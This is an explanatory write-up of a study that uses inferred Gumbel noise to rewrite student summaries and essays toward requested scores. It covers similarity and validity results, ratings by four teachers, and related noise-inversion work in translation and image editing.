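McNichols and colleagues used two collections of student writing scored by human graders. CLASSE contains 4,689 summaries of short passages by students in grades 3 to 12, about 68 words each, with scores from 1 to 4 on five criteria. DREsS contains 2,279 essays by university students learning English, about 310 words each, with scores from 1 to 5 on three criteria. They generated 2,000 rewrites for CLASSE and 1,200 for DREsS, and requested every possible change of score equally often, so half of the requests were for a worse text.

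Similarity here is one minus the ratio of the character edit distance to the length of the longer text. This measure penalizes additions, so a rewrite that kept every word but doubled the length would score only 0.5.

For validity, a version of GPT-4.1-mini trained on human scores graded each rewrite, and the researchers compared its grades with the requested scores using quadratic weighted kappa:

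$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of rewrites with requested score $i$ and grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The grader's agreement with human graders was 0.62 on CLASSE and 0.60 on DREsS, and the agreement between two human graders on CLASSE was 0.64.

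All the results below come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first three methods only prompt it. "Minimal edit" asks for as few changes as possible, "examples" adds sample texts for each score, and "identify and replace" has the model find the phrases responsible for the old score and rewrite them.

| Method | CLASSE similarity | CLASSE validity | DREsS similarity | DREsS validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
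| Minimal edit | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Examples | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.264 |
| Identify and replace | 0.498 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Replay, no training | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.382 | 0.151 | 0.290 | 0.102 |
| Fine-tuning and replay | 0.795 | −0.026 | 0.733 | −0.005 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Gumbel Machine (all three) | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

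The Gumbel Machine has much higher validity than the prompting methods on CLASSE, but this comes from the training, since the trained model does slightly better without replay. On CLASSE, replay raises similarity by 0.07 and lowers validity by 0.02. On DREsS, it raises similarity by 0.25 and lowers validity by 0.20.

Fine-tuning with replay but without DPO gives the highest similarity and a validity of about zero. These rewrites mostly repeat the student's text, but they must have moved a little in the requested direction. The requested score always differs from the text's current score, so with a perfect grader, a method that returned every text unchanged would have a validity of −0.33 on CLASSE and −0.25 on DREsS.

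With prompting alone, a larger model can do about as well as the Gumbel Machine on the much smaller Llama. On DREsS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the identify and replace prompt reached a similarity of 0.477 and a validity of 0.405, practically the same as the Gumbel Machine. On CLASSE, the same prompt had higher similarity (0.554) but lower validity (0.434) than the Gumbel Machine.

It's hard to tell how much of the added similarity comes from the inferred noise. Replay at $\beta = 0.1$ also lowers the effective temperature, and a model with the student's text in its prompt may copy more of it at a low temperature, regardless of the noise. The right comparison would be between replay and generation with fresh noise at the same scale, but the table compares replay with ordinary generation at a temperature the paper does not state.

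Another experiment avoids this problem by setting $\beta = 1$, where replay doesn't lower the temperature. The untrained model reached a similarity of 0.612 on CLASSE, about twice the 0.314 it reached with the minimal-edit prompt alone, so inferred noise can have a real effect. But when the researchers removed the student's text from the prompt, both for inferring the noise and for replaying it, similarity dropped to 0.331. The noise therefore seems to work mainly by reinforcing what the model can already copy from the prompt.

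One published rewrite shows this copying. A student's 48-word summary about civil service jobs ends with a sentence about the benefits outweighing the time-consuming process. The rewrite inserts new material, then repeats that sentence almost word for word, with two spelling mistakes corrected. The rewrite is already 57 words long when it reaches the sentence, so the inferred noise had almost certainly run out and the model must have taken the sentence from its prompt.

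### Ratings by four teachers

Four people with experience teaching English in the United States each compared rewrites of the same 50 CLASSE summaries. For every summary, they saw one rewrite by the Gumbel Machine and one by the minimal-edit prompt, without knowing which was which. Both rewrites were meant to earn the top score of 4. The automated grader's average scores were nearly equal, at 3.64 for the Gumbel Machine and 3.68 for minimal edit.

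If prompting alone gets average scores this close to a 4, much of its low validity in the main tests probably comes from requests for worse writing, which chat models are bad at producing. A tool that only has to show students improved versions of their writing would not need that ability.

| Question | Gumbel Machine, average (1 to 3) | Minimal edit, average (1 to 3) | Gumbel Machine preferred | Minimal edit preferred | No difference |
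|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 2.58 | 2.64 | 83 | 82 | 35 |
| Similarity | 1.77 | 1.67 | 64 | 39 | 97 |
| Usefulness | 2.43 | 2.46 | 88 | 78 | 34 |

The teachers found the Gumbel Machine's rewrites more similar to the originals, but the difference was small, though statistically significant ($p \approx 0.02$ for the direct comparisons). They saw no difference in almost half of the comparisons, and both methods had average similarity ratings below 2, the rating for slight similarity. The methods did not differ significantly in usefulness overall.

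McNichols and colleagues report that in the 64 comparisons where a teacher found the Gumbel Machine's rewrite more similar, the teacher also found it more useful 47 times and less useful 16 times. They take this to suggest that similarity makes feedback more useful. The totals imply the reverse pattern in the other 136 comparisons, where teachers found the Gumbel Machine more useful 41 times and minimal edit more useful 62 times.

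The link between the two ratings may not be causal. A teacher who liked one rewrite may have rated it higher on every question. In the same 64 comparisons, teachers also judged the Gumbel Machine's rewrite the bigger improvement 44 times and the smaller one 17 times, although staying close to the original doesn't in itself improve a text. No students took part, so the study doesn't measure whether students learn more from these rewrites.

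### Noise for text that no model sampled

The algorithm for inferring noise accepts any string, whether or not the model produced it. Gu, Im and Li (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding*, already used this to train translation systems. Such systems often choose their output by beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable complete one. Gu and colleagues inferred Gumbel noise for these translations too, using the exact top-down method. They describe the noise as coming from some special, usually unknown distribution $Q$, which for ordinary sampling is the standard Gumbel distribution.

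For human writing, $Q$ has to make up for every difference between the writer and the model. Imagine a student who writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, while the model still gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The noise of the observed token averages 1.38 in the model's own text but 2.16 in the student's, because the student so often picks the token the model considers unlikely. The changed model turns the student's tokens into counterfactuals with these probabilities:

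| Source of the original text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Student | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The counterfactuals follow the changed model's own probabilities if the text came from the original model, but not if the student wrote it, because the noise then carries over the student's preference for C. This is useful in a revision, which should still sound like the student, but it means the "noise" contains the writer's vocabulary, habits and intentions along with whatever was random.

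People have used the same effect to edit images. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2023) infers noise for existing pictures and finds that it encodes their structure more strongly than regular sampling noise does, which makes it better for editing. In He and colleagues' sentence experiments, the recorded corrections helped turn "It was dull and confusing" into "It was clear and surprising". GPT-4 judged that 95% of their edited sentences kept the original structure, compared with 30% when the model filled in the sentence from scratch.

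Dao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing*, deliberately moved further from realistic noise. Their basic method gives the observed token ordinary Gumbel noise and pushes the other tokens' scores below that token's score. This preserved too little of the picture's background. The way the noise is drawn may be part of the reason, since in the three-token example it would keep an observed C only 20% of the time, against 71% with exact noise. They therefore kept every other token's score at least 18 below the winner's. At full strength, another token can then win only if the new prompt raises its odds against the observed token by a factor of more than 65 million. They relax this constraint by blending in more fresh noise as the finer details of the image appear.

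McNichols and colleagues say explicitly that their rewrites are counterfactuals under a proxy model, not claims about what the student would have written, since a student plans ahead and revises while the model generates text strictly from left to right. They also think the quality of the proxy matters. An untrained model assigns low probability to student writing, including its mistakes, so the noise inferred with it is, in their words, "residual-like rather than meaningful".

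The experiments offer some support for this. On CLASSE, replay raised similarity by 0.25 without training and by 0.41 after fine-tuning on student texts. On DREsS, the corresponding gains were 0.10 and 0.44. The gains were probably larger after fine-tuning because a model trained on student writing more often ranks the student's next word near the top, where even scaled-down noise can be enough to select it. The lower temperature may also account for part of the gain if fine-tuning made the model more likely to copy.
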